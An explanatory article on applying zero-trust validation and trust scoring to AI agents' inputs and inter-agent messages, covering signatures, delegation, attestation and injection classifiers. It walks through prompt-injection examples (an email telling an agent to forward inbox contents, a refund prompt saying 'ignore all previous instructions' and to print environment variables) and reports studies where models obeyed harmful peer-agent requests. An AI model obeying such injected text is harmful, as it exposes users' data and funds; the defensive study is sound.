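# Zero-trust validation and trust scoring for the inputs and messages of AI agents

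## Zero trust, and why it is applied to what AI agents read

For AI agents, zero-trust validation means checking each piece of text an agent receives just before the agent acts on it, regardless of who sent it. Trust scoring turns the results into a number, which a system can use to allow an action, restrict it, block it or hold it for a person to decide. Both ideas come from network security, where they concerned people and devices requesting access to a company's files and services. Much of the difficulty in applying them to agents arises because text is a different kind of object from an access request.

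### Agents and the text they act on

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return, though usage varies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, says the term has no settled definition and takes it to mean a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, emphasizes autonomy instead, describing agents as systems that plan and carry out actions in real systems with little human oversight.

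A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends a payment. The tool output is whatever the tool returns. Often it is an application programming interface (API) response, the structured data that another organisation's server returns when a program sends it a request. The software around the model adds the tool output to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next step. The context also contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of earlier steps.

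Some deployments divide a job among several agents. An inter-agent message is text or data that one agent sends to another and that enters the receiver's context. The message is more input for the receiver, and it may contain material that the sender has just taken from a web page.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum separates direct injection, where a user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text sits in a web page, document or tool output that the agent retrieves. In its example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attacker only has to send the email and doesn't need a password.

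Text can also mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything improper. Suppose a company runs a research agent, which keeps supplier records current by reading the suppliers' APIs, and a payment agent, which pays invoices. The company has paid one supplier into the same bank account for three years, and a $40,000 invoice is due on Friday. On Wednesday the supplier's API returns a new account number, because an attacker has broken into the supplier's system and changed it. The research agent tells the payment agent that the supplier's bank account has changed. This is false, but the message has a valid signature and follows the agreed format. If the payment agent acts on it, the money goes to the attacker, even though both agents did their jobs and nothing told them to ignore their instructions.

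### Zero trust as NIST describes it

Corporate networks used to rely on a perimeter. A firewall separated inside from outside, and employees who logged in could reach many resources. An attacker who got past the firewall could also move from one machine to the next with little to stop them. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a corporate security group, publicised the idea of limiting the trust given on the basis of network location, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named the approach "zero trust".

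The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. It starts from the premise that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside, and approval for one resource does not carry over to another. Each subject (a person, program or device that asks for something) gets the least privilege that its task requires, so someone who only needs to read a file cannot also change it. Designers also assume that an attacker is already on the network.

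Three components put this into practice. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. The policy administrator carries the decision out by opening or closing the path between the subject and the resource. The enforcement point is the gate on that path, and every request has to go through it. (NIST's *Glossary* groups the engine and the administrator together as the "policy decision point", a term that turns up often in product literature.)

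Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to the human resources database. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine evaluates the request and logs its decision. If the engine approves, the administrator sends the laptop and the gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a session key, and encrypted traffic begins. The connection ends when the work is finished, or earlier if the administrator cuts it in response to a security event. All the traffic about permissions runs on a "control plane" that ordinary machines cannot reach directly, while the records travel on a separate "data plane". A language model's context has no comparable separation.

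### The trust algorithm

Rose and colleagues call the procedure the policy engine uses to reach its decision the "trust algorithm". Its inputs are the request itself, a database of subjects and their privileges, the known state of the company's devices, the minimum requirements for the requested resource, and outside reports of current attacks. They draw two distinctions between trust algorithms, and nearly every scheme for scoring agents can be classified by both.

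One distinction concerns how the algorithm combines its evidence. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from the values that each source supplies and from weights that the organisation has chosen. NIST prints no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

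S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the value from one source (such as the strength of the login or whether the laptop has its security updates), and each w is the weight of that source. The engine grants the request if S exceeds the threshold for the requested resource. Otherwise it denies the request or reduces the privileges, for instance by allowing the subject to read a file but not write to it. The weights and thresholds need planning and testing before they work. With a sum, a high value from one source can make up for a low value from another unless the designer adds a rule against it, whereas one failed condition on a list stops the request.

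The other distinction is between singular algorithms, which evaluate each request by itself, and contextual algorithms, which also consider the subject's recent activity. In NIST's example, an employee in an agency's HR department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records in a working day, but one day the requests from that account pass 100. Each request comes from a valid account and falls within the employee's role, so a singular algorithm may well approve the hundredth on the same grounds as the first. A contextual algorithm can send an alert because the pattern fits an attacker who has taken over the account and is copying records. Requests outside business hours can trigger the same alert.

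The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. The table shows each combination for the HR account. The details of the rules are illustrative.

| | Singular | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria-based** | Valid login, approved laptop and HR role: every record opens | The same conditions plus a limit of 100 records a day: access stops at the limit |
| **Score-based** | Login, laptop and role give the same score each time: every record opens | The score falls as the day's count moves away from 20 to 30: access narrows, or someone gets an alert |

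Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, and think contextual scoring gives the most flexible control. But the policy engine must then keep a history of every subject, and a system that keeps asking people to log in again during normal work soon becomes a nuisance.

### From access requests to content

NIST's document defines subjects to include "applications and other non-human entities", so it already covers an agent that asks for a file. But the architecture protects resources from the subjects that request them. When an agent calls a supplier's API, the agent is the subject, and the harm comes in the reply. NIST does ask for secure communication with source authentication, which would establish that the reply came from the supplier's server and that nobody altered it in transit. Both are true of the reply in the bank-account case, so this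 requirement would not catch it.

The argument for extending zero trust from requests to content can be set out like this:

1. What an agent does depends on all the text in its context.
2. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. A sender's identity or network location does not limit what the sender's text says.
4. So a system must check inputs for what they contain, and must do so when the agent uses them.

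Agents are useful because their actions depend on their context. An agent that ignored its tool outputs could not do research or pay the right invoice. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, pointed out in a submission to NIST that inputs can change an agent's behaviour with no change to its code. Conventional security checks often look for altered code, and here they would find none. A given sentence in the context may not affect a given action, but the argument for zero trust requires only that it could, and that nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

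The claim that models do not reliably separate instructions from data is empirical. Developers train models to rank instructions so that the developer's text overrides text from a web page. The Frontier Model Forum lists this training among current practices, but still attributes prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The networks NIST describes keep commands and records on separate planes, whereas a model receives both as one stream of text and has to learn to tell them apart. Further training could make models better at this, so the premise could weaken over time.

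Even if it did, part of the argument would still hold. The false account number in the invented case is data, and the payment agent treats it as data, so an agent that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would still send the $40,000 to the attacker. There are therefore two arguments. The first concerns the hijacking of agents and depends on their confusing instructions with data. The second concerns false information and depends only on the agents' reliance on context and the gap between a text's sender and its content. Better models may eventually solve the first problem, but it is not obvious that they could solve the second, because the text of a well-made false message may contain no sign that it is false.

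The premise closest to NIST's original reasoning is that a genuine sender does not guarantee reliable content. Zero trust began with the idea that a location inside the network proves little about a request. The HR example goes further because the account is genuine and its requests are still suspect. Likewise, a genuine sender can pass on a false or harmful message, whether it is malicious, compromised or, like the research agent, working correctly. A signature shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed since, but not whether the message is true.

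Checking text each time an agent uses it takes more work than checking it once on arrival, but there are two reasons to do it. First, text persists. The Frontier Model Forum notes that malicious inputs can enter an agent's memory, spread to other agents and reappear in later decisions, long after the original source has gone. Second, the risk depends on the action, which isn't yet known when the text arrives. An account number in a summary of supplier news can do little damage, but the same number in a payment order can cost the company $40,000. NIST's rule that approval for one resource does not extend to another applies here almost unchanged.

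This argument shows that checking the sender is not enough, but it does not show that checking the content will work. A company might instead limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that no agent should at once have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email attack described above needs all three. A comparable rule would let the payment agent pay only into accounts that a person has entered, so the false message could not move any money. However, suppliers do change banks, and a person would have to handle every change. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the system must either check the content when the agent uses it or prevent the agent from taking actions for which the content would matter. In practice, a company will probably want to do some of each.

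### The objection that nobody can verify everything

One can object that zero trust, taken literally, is impossible. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the AI developer's announcement of a security guide for companies, summarizes the principle as "trust nothing, verify everything, and assume breach has already occurred". But every verification relies on something. If the payment agent's software checks the signature, it relies on the key. If it compares the new account with the company's records, it relies on the records. An employee who telephones the supplier has to believe whoever answers. If nothing deserves trust until someone has verified it, the checking either never ends or ends at something the company trusts without verification.

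In NIST's document, however, Rose and colleagues write that the uncertainties in access decisions "cannot be eliminated", and they aim to shrink what they call implicit trust zones. They give the example of an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area beyond it, passengers and staff alike, is trusted without further checks. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to what they protect, so that each one has a smaller area behind it.

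The bank-account case shows how a company can shrink the zone of implicit trust. If the payment agent accepts every signed message from the company's own agents, the zone contains the research agent, every source that agent reads, and everyone who can write to those sources, including the attacker in the supplier's system. If the company instead holds any change of bank details until an employee has called the supplier on a number that was on file before the change, it still trusts the number, the employee and the person who answers without verifying them, but an attacker who controls only the supplier's API no longer gets paid.

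This seems to me the wrong place to ask for certainty, and the objection fails against the principle as NIST states it.

The objection is stronger against particular checks. An administrator can count the resources behind a network gateway and see the trusted zone get smaller, but a filter that flags suspicious messages moves some of the company's trust onto the filter, and how much that helps depends on how often the filter is wrong. The company also has to trust the policy engine. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator with access to its rules can make mistakes or unapproved changes, so they want every change logged.

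The document also limits its tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners. They do not cover anonymous public processes, because an organisation cannot impose its policies on strangers. Agents, however, routinely read web pages by unknown authors. These pages offer no account to authenticate and no device to inspect, so a check can examine only the text and what the agent is about to do with it.

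### How guidance in 2026 makes the extension

By 2026, it was widely accepted that zero trust has a place in agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January, named zero trust architecture and least privilege among the measures already in use. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed more than 80 substantive replies and found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. The official digest, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need to be adapted for agents. OpenAI, in a paper for corporate security teams, also lists zero trust among the frameworks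 being extended. These sources are evidence of what practitioners believe, and several of those practitioners sell agents. The sources do not measure whether the adapted principles stop attacks.

The guidance on content is less detailed. Anthropic's guide, published in May 2026, has three tiers of controls and an implementation plan that covers input and output controls, identity, access and memory protection. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access-control software, the guide describes format and length checks as limited because agents' inputs are free-form and unpredictable. It adds techniques that mark off untrusted text for the model, classifiers that filter it, and human approval for high-risk actions.

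In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends similar measures without using the term "zero trust", and is more explicit about how far to rely on them. The Forum argues that agent security "should not rely on detection alone" because research on prompt injection is still maturing, and that developers should also set fixed limits on tools and actions outside the model's reasoning, where no text in the context can override them.

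## What a verified sender proves about a message

The research agent's message about the supplier's new bank account has a valid signature, so a company might well call it "trusted", a word that covers four different properties. A message is authentic if it came from the agent named as its sender, and intact if nobody has altered it since. It is authorised if the sender may make this particular request. It is true if its contents are accurate. The bank-account message is false, although it is authentic, intact and authorised.

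| Property | What establishes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | A signature made with a key registered to that agent | Whether somebody has stolen the key or hijacked the agent |
| **Intact** | The same signature, which fails if any part of the message changes | Whether the text was already wrong when the agent signed it |
| **Authorised** | A policy, and often a token recording the sender's permissions | Whether this permitted request is a good idea |
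| **True** | Comparison with evidence that does not depend on the sender | Whether that evidence is right |

Sharif argues in an Internet-Draft (a proposal to the body that develops internet standards) that current practice conflates such questions for agents. The draft separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust into five layers.

### A signed exchange, step by step

Suppose the research agent wants the payment agent to replace the account number in one supplier's record. Well before the research agent sends that message, the company creates a pair of keys for it. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The company lists the public key beside the agent's name in a directory, and every later step relies on that entry being correct.

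Many agents don't have their own key. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposal for a trust protocol between agents, cites a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre that describes agents as commonly running under generic service accounts, with no dedicated identity. If five agents share an account and its key, a signature identifies the account but not the agent. Under Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, each agent must have a verifiable digital identity, and there must be a record of which agent acted under whose authority.

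The signing itself is a job for the ordinary software around the model, which can keep the private key out of the model's context. The software has to decide what the signature covers. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a request as a tuple of seven items:

q = (id, α, res, c, pid, n, t)

Here id is the agent's identifier, α the action with its tool and arguments, and res the resource. In the supplier case, the action is an update with the new account number, and the resource is the supplier's record. The context c can include the risk level or the state of the session, and pid identifies the exact version of the policy that applies. The nonce n is a number used only once, and t is the time for which the request is valid.

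An attacker can exploit whatever the cryptographic proof leaves out. Another agent can reuse the proof if it does not cover the agent's identity, and proof that one request satisfied the policy can authorise a different request if it does not cover the action. The software must also write the request in a single fixed format, because otherwise two requests with the same meaning could produce different bytes, and it might be unclear which one was approved. It then computes a hash of the request, a short digest that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hash with the private key.

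When the message arrives, the payment agent's software looks up the sender's public key, computes the hash again and checks the signature against that hash. If someone on the network has changed one digit of the account number, the check fails. The software then compares t with the clock and rejects the message if it has expired.

A copy of a valid message is also valid, so an attacker who recorded a genuine order to pay an invoice could send it again. To prevent this, the receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and refuses any repeat. Expiry keeps the list short, because the receiver can delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass the time check. These checks establish only that the message is fresh. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a timing check does not establish that the business fact in the message still holds.

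### Delegation that narrows at each hop

A valid signature doesn't prove that the research agent may ask for the change. To check that, the payment agent's software needs a policy and, when authority passes through several agents, a delegation token. A delegation token is a signed statement in which one party gives another a limited part of its own authority. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its framework aims to let people delegate authority to agents and restrict it while keeping a clear chain of accountability.

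Suppose the finance manager gives a coordinating agent permission to update supplier records and pay approved invoices of up to $50,000 until Friday. The coordinating agent issues the research agent a smaller token, which covers reading the APIs of 12 suppliers and proposing updates to their records until Wednesday night. The research agent hands one lookup to a helper, with a token to read one supplier's API for ten minutes. If P₀ is the set of actions that the manager permitted, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets in the two later tokens, then

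P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

Each holder can remove permissions but cannot add any. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and confirms that each set of permissions falls within the previous one. If the helper then sends a payment order, the verifier rejects it even if its signature is genuine, because the research agent's token did not include permission to make payments. These checks are unlikely to be too slow. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández cite a token design by Prakash whose reference implementations take less than a millisecond to verify.

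They also stress that authentication and delegation may both be necessary, but neither is sufficient to authorise a specific request, since a delegation usually covers a broad class of operations. The research agent's token lets it propose updates to supplier records, including replacing a supplier's bank account with the attacker's. A company could write a tighter policy, such as forbidding agents to propose a new bank account for a supplier with an open invoice, but it would have to anticipate the danger.

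The action a system carries out may also differ from the request a verifier approved. If the payment agent submits one order for checking and its software executes another, the proofs about the first order don't apply to the second. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat the link between approval and execution as an open problem in the design of agent systems. The practical precaution is for the enforcement point to execute exactly the bytes it checked, without letting the model rewrite them after the check.

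### Identity in MCP and A2A

Two common agent protocols leave much of this checking to whoever builds the system: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find and message one another. Yoon, Kim and Seo (2025) say that standard MCP makes authentication, encryption and authorisation optional or leaves them to the implementation. Later versions may be stricter, but a company cannot tell from an MCP connection alone which of the checks above took place.

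Yoon and colleagues propose an extension that makes all three mandatory. Their design also gives each response a "reliability score" that measures how closely the connection meets the requested level of security. An attacker who controls a supplier's server could return a false account number and still get a high score.

In A2A, agents find each other through Agent Cards, which are published metadata about identity and capabilities that agents read before any interaction. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which spoofed cards changed which agent got the work. An agent reading a card therefore needs separate proof that the card belongs to the agent it describes. Even with that proof, the list of capabilities is still a claim by whoever wrote the card.

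### The hijacked agent with valid credentials

Suppose hidden text on a supplier's web page takes over the research agent. The agent still has its key, so its messages are authentic and intact. Its tokens are also valid, so the attacker doesn't need to steal any credentials. The agent's narrow token blocks a payment order, but any request the token permits goes through.

Attestation, in its usual sense of proving which software a machine is running, would not detect the hijacked research agent. In a typical design, the machine hashes each program as it loads, and a protected chip signs the list of hashes with a key that ordinary programs cannot read. A remote verifier then compares the list with the approved versions. This would expose an agent whose code or model somebody had replaced, but the hijacked agent runs the approved program and model, and only the text in its context has changed.

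*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that another party can use without taking the issuer's word for it. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the behaviour of agents in high-performance computing, where many scientists share one cluster of machines and one file system. An agent there inherits all its user's permissions, and a hijacker could use its existing encrypted connection to the language model to send data out.

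The AEGIS system starts from a profile of what the agent's task requires: which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job on the cluster, so that nobody can substitute a looser one. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.

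The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also examines agents together, because one hijacked agent can leave data in a shared folder for another to send out. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes the credentials. Unlike NIST's enforcement point, AEGIS acts after the violation, so some harm may already have happened.

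Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on a working installation, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median detection delay was about half a second, mostly because they launched the attacks midway through a one-second reporting window. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine, which is very little scientific data, but even 50 bytes can hold a password.

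They also replayed the attacks in a controlled simulation to compare AEGIS with other defences. A filter for data leaks, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and software that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none. AEGIS caught three with its default settings, and all four when an optional layer that searches for known injection patterns was turned on.

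Six ordinary workflows with 42 actions raised no alerts. Even if those actions had been a random sample of normal work, which they were not, the false-flag rate could still be almost 7% per action at 95% confidence. The test shows that the design can work on attacks and profiles that its developers chose, but how often it would interrupt real scientists is still unknown.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A hijacked agent that copies files from another project departs from its profile and gets caught. But if the hijacker only wants the research agent to report a wrong account number, the agent breaks no rule, because it still opens the usual files, contacts the usual addresses and sends the usual kind of message.

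### The honest agent with a false source

In the original bank-account case, every check on the sender succeeds because nobody has hijacked the research agent. Its key is safe, its token covers the report, its software is the approved version and its behaviour fits any reasonable profile. If the supplier's server signs its own responses, the attacker who controls the server can probably get a signature as well.

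A natural response is to require more signatures. Zhu and colleagues have worked out how far this helps. For a protected action x, such as a payment, the policy lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. The tool accepts a proof π only if

Verify(π) = Bind(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (some approved group Q has all signed)

Bind means that the signatures cover this claim, this object and this action, and Fresh means that they are recent enough. Zhu and colleagues then define the authority cut κ, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim:

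κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all approved groups Q

κ is 1 when one signer is required. If any two of three managers can approve a $100 expense claim, κ is 2, so an attacker who controls one manager's key cannot approve a claim alone. The result depends on several assumptions: different parties control the keys, nobody can forge or share them, honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims, and the verifier has no independent access to the truth.

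The bank-account case gets around the bound while meeting these assumptions as worded. Suppose the company requires signatures from two of three research agents, and all three read the same supplier API. The authority cut is 2, but the attacker doesn't need to compromise any signers, because two honest agents will sign the false number based on evidence that looks good. Extra signatures protect against stolen keys and hijacked signers, but they protect against false information only if the signers have different sources, for instance if one agent reads the API and an employee telephones the supplier.

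Experiments by Zhu and colleagues distinguish the actions a model requests from those a tool carries out. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool carried out none of these requests, as expected from a fixed rule that rejects invalid proofs. In another test, which used only Llama, a false claim could pass the same check if it had a valid proof from compromised signers. A signature check in ordinary code is therefore valuable even when the model is unreliable, but it cannot show whether a claim is true. To judge that, a system has to examine the content and compare it with other evidence.

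### How models respond to other agents

The checks described so far run in software outside the model. The model itself also reacts to who seems to be speaking, and some evidence suggests it trusts other agents too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that of 18 models available in mid-2025, 17 complied with a harmful request from a user, 15 with one from a retrieved document, and all 18 with one from a peer agent. A model counted as complying if it did so once in up to 18 attempts, and the difference rests on three models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a model obeys each kind of sender. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

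One possible cause is how developers connect agents. Chat models receive text under labelled roles, such as system, user and tool. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), which tested how readily 12 models follow instructions, notes that agents often instruct each other through the user role. A peer's message then has the same standing as a request from the person the agent works for. Seven of the 12 models followed the user's instruction in both of the study's tests. It is plausible that models defer to peers as they do to users, but the study did not test agents instructing one another.

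Mao and colleagues studied a different form of deference, in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to four subagents. They gave one subagent a risky goal, kept the other three loyal to the user, and varied the identity each subagent displayed. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100%.

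The risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. The scoring was also done by a language model, which agreed well but not perfectly with human experts. The effect of labels is easier to interpret. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response almost three times as often. Verified labels would prevent that swap, but a subagent with an accurate label can still give bad advice.

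Zhu and colleagues tested how genuine credentials affect whether models act on a claim. They paired tasks so that a model saw the same text in both versions, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. When the claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases for true claims were similar, as expected from the design, since no model could have told the two versions apart. The credentials made the models much more willing to act without giving them any information about whether the claim was true.

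This doesn't happen with every credential. A later test presented a verified identity without any delegated authority. With or without the identity, Claude never acted on the false claims and Llama acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero when the identity was added, but it also acted less often on true claims. A note that the sender is verified can therefore make a model more likely to act on a claim, make it less likely to, or have no effect.

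These results favour checking identity in code and telling the model little about the result. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the subagents' identities from the orchestrator helped most consistently. The payment agent's software can reject a message with a bad signature before the model sees it, and pass on a message with a valid one without adding a label that could make the model more likely to believe it. Some tasks do require the model to know the source, since a supplier's statement about its own bank account deserves different treatment from a stranger's. In those cases the software could give the model the source as a plain fact and let the policy engine decide what that source may change.

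## Checking the content of API responses and agent messages

To check a message's content, a system has to compare it with a fixed format, a business rule, another record, examples of earlier attacks, or the agent's task. It makes sense to start with the simplest comparison, which takes a few lines of ordinary code, and to use a second language model last.

In the supplier case, suppose the API response has five fields: the supplier's ID, its account number, the currency, the date of the last change and a free-text note. The account number belongs to the attacker, who has also used the note to tell any agent reading the record that this supplier's invoices need no approval. The response contains both a false value and an injected instruction, and a check that stops one may not stop the other.

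### Format and type

A schema lists the fields a response must contain and the type of value each may hold. Ordinary code rejects the response if a field is missing or unexpected, or if the account number contains letters where the format allows only digits. Many account formats also include check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, which expose most typing errors. The attacker's number passes all these checks because it belongs to a real account.

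The note passes too, if the schema allows any text there. The designer could instead restrict the field to one of five standard payment terms, which would remove nearly all the room for an instruction. A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so the difference is easy to calculate:

- one of five options: log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits
- a date in the next year: log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits
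- an eight-digit account number: log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits
- 500 characters of free text, with 95 possible characters: 500 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,285 bits

Restricting a field to a fixed type protects the agent from hijacking but doesn't verify that the value is true. If a payment terms field accepts only "30 days" and four other values, an attacker can't write "skip the approval" in it, but can still choose a false value from the permitted ones. A false value does little harm in payment terms, but in an account number it is enough to redirect a payment.

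Web pages and emails are mostly free text, so a company can have a separate model with no tools read them and return only the typed value. Hostile text may hijack that model, but the worst it can then pass on is a wrong value of the right type. This doesn't suit every task. If someone asks the research agent why a supplier changed banks, the agent needs the supplier's sentences, which a fixed type would exclude.

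### Ranges and business rules

A value of the right type can still break a rule. The company might refuse any invoice that exceeds its purchase order, or any payment to an account that changed in the last ten days. The second rule would hold the $40,000 past Friday, before anyone knew the number was false, and give the real supplier time to complain. It would also delay payment to every supplier that really had changed banks.

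*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes Google's open-source refund agent, which applies rules of this kind outside the model. The agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short Python program to calculate deductions, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt. In the example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a program that prints the server's environment variables, where software often keeps passwords and keys. A line in the developer's instructions forbidding refunds above the order total would not be a reliable defence, because the attack tries to make the model ignore those instructions. The design therefore assumes that the model may comply with the attack, and adds three protections around it.

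Each agent signs every database write with its own key, which in production stays inside a hardware module, and the database verifies the signature before it accepts a row. A background audit checks the stored rows again and raises an alert if, for example, someone has changed a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database. Signatures don't protect against a deceived or hijacked agent, which would still sign the $10,000 refund with its genuine key.

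The code the agent writes also runs in isolation, in a sandbox called gVisor that sits between the program and the server's operating system. The program gets no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory and five seconds to run. If it prints environment variables, it can print only those of the sandbox, and it cannot send anything out.

The last is a gateway that applies fixed rules to incoming prompts and outgoing database commands. The sample code blocks card numbers, certain secret keys, any text containing one of six listed strings, and any update to the orders table that does not contain "149.00". As printed, the six strings would not catch the attack in the post. They include "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the customer writes "ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000". The prompt would reach the model, and the rule about the amount would then stop the $10,000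 refund. But that rule would also allow a refund of $9,149, because "9149.00" contains "149.00", and block a correct refund on a $60 order.

This is demonstration code, and the repair is simple. The gateway should look up the order and compare numbers:

refund ≤ amount paid − refunds already made

No wording of the customer's request can change the result of that comparison. Experimental evidence also supports keeping such checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's responses before delivery, let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. Filtering those responses was easier than checking a payment, though, because the testers had planted the secrets and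 knew what to block.

### Comparison with an independent source

The refund rule works because the company already has the correct value in a database that the customer cannot change. When a message gives a new bank account number for a supplier, the company has only the old one on file. Comparing the two flags an attacker's number, but also every genuine change. To tell them apart, the company has to check with a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by calling the supplier or using a bank service that matches account numbers to their holders' names.

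As with extra signatures, a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the API and a second source each give a false account number for one supplier in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both are false for about one supplier in a million. If the second source is a directory that copies the API every night, both are still false for about one in 1,000. Before relying on a second source, the company should find out who can write to it and where its data comes from.

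This check tests most directly whether the content is true, but it is often unavailable. There may be nothing to compare with a research agent's summary of a supplier's reputation, and phoning to confirm every changed postal address would cost more than most of the errors do.

### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each tool output, typically between 0 and 1, and the system drops or marks any output above a threshold. The classifier has a fair chance of catching the instruction in the supplier's note, but nothing about the account number resembles an attack.

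Developers often report excellent results for these classifiers. PromptSentinel-X, for example, reached 98.49% accuracy with a 0.5% false-flag rate on 465 test records, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that the training and test data came from the same distribution. An agent's tool outputs may look quite different from that data.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how much this matters for 15 detectors, using three datasets. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so every output was known to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data and ran the calls again. Any output that changed contained an attack. The third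 dataset, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code.

The table gives the detection rates of six of the detectors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text. The last column gives each detector's false-flag rate at its default threshold.

| Detector | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA | False flags by default, AgentDojo / τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
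| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% / 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% / 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% / 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% / 66.9% |

A company that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every AgentDojo attack. The form of the training data seems to explain this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both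 agent benchmarks, was trained on structured documents and tool responses.

False flags soon add up over a task. PIGuard gave the harmless output "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00, and at its default threshold it would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. If a detector flags a fraction f of harmless outputs, and a task has n of them, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

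provided the flags are independent. At a false-flag rate of 1%, a task with 50 tool outputs has about a 40% chance of an interruption.

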